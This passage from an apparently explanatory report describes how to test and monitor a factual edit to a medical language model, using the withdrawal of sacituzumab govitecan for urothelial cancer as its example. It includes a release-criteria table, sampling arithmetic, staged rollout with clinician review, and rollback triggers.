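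A partial correction could be worse than an edit that fails completely. If the edit failed completely, the developer would see the bad test result and might block answers about the drug or add a warning. A partial correction might instead lead the developer to remove a block that was protecting patients. If a clinician later complained about the model's advice, an investigator might ask the model directly, get the right answer, and dismiss the complaint.

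The effect on a clinician may depend on the order of the questions. If a clinician first asks whether the guideline still recommends sacituzumab govitecan, the edited model will say that it doesn't, and the clinician may then trust a treatment plan that includes the drug under another name or in a longer list. A clinician who gets the plan first and then asks about the drug will see a contradiction that the unedited model would not have produced. No study appears to have tested how clinicians react to a partly corrected model.

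### A test plan for one edit

The plan below assumes a 1% limit and uses the removal of sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer as the example. The developer should write down the pass criteria before making the edit, as a change control plan would require. The developer should also run every test on the unedited model and on a model with a sham edit.

| Step | What to test | Criterion for release |
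|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The drug's status, and separately the options for the disease, with 10 answers to each | All answers right |
| Paraphrases | About 30 wordings from clinicians and patients, including some that assume the drug is still recommended | All answers right |
| Patient cases | 300 real questions, drawn at random, in which the fact affects the right advice | No answer recommends the drug for urothelial cancer |
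| Near neighbours | The drug's use in breast cancer, its contraindications and doses, and the same for trastuzumab deruxtecan | No new dangerous error, after a clinician has reviewed every changed answer |
| Earlier edits | Every earlier correction, with a direct question and a patient case for each | None lost |

Testing on patient cases is the most expensive step, and most edits would probably fail it, so the developer should try 20 cases first. An edit that fails 10% of cases has an 88% chance of failing at least one of the 20. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote each answer should grade the full set. If the old drug was the only option the model gave before the edit, the clinicians should also check what it now recommends instead.

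The developer should retest all the earlier edits, since a sample could easily miss a broken one. If one of 100 edits has failed, testing 10 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

Once the edit passes, the developer can release it to some users first and have clinicians read the answers. Included Health, a healthcare company, tried a new AI assistant with half of its patients in 2025, and clinicians reviewed every clinical conversation daily for seven weeks. The company reports that 96% of the responses were accurate. Reviewers checking an edited fact should look for questions about the disease as well as the drug.

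Monitoring is slow when relevant questions are rare. At 100 such questions a month, reviewers would need three months without a failure to confirm a failure rate below 1%, and 30 months to confirm one below 0.1%. The guideline could easily have changed again by then.

The developer also has to decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. For a potentially fatal error, one confirmed case should be enough. For a less serious one, four failures in 100 questions would be a reasonable trigger, since a true failure rate of 1% would produce that many less than 2% of the time. A rollback brings back the old advice along with the old weights, so it needs a fallback, such as blocking answers about the drug. Thede and colleagues recommend that a deployed model abstain when its recommendation might cause harm.
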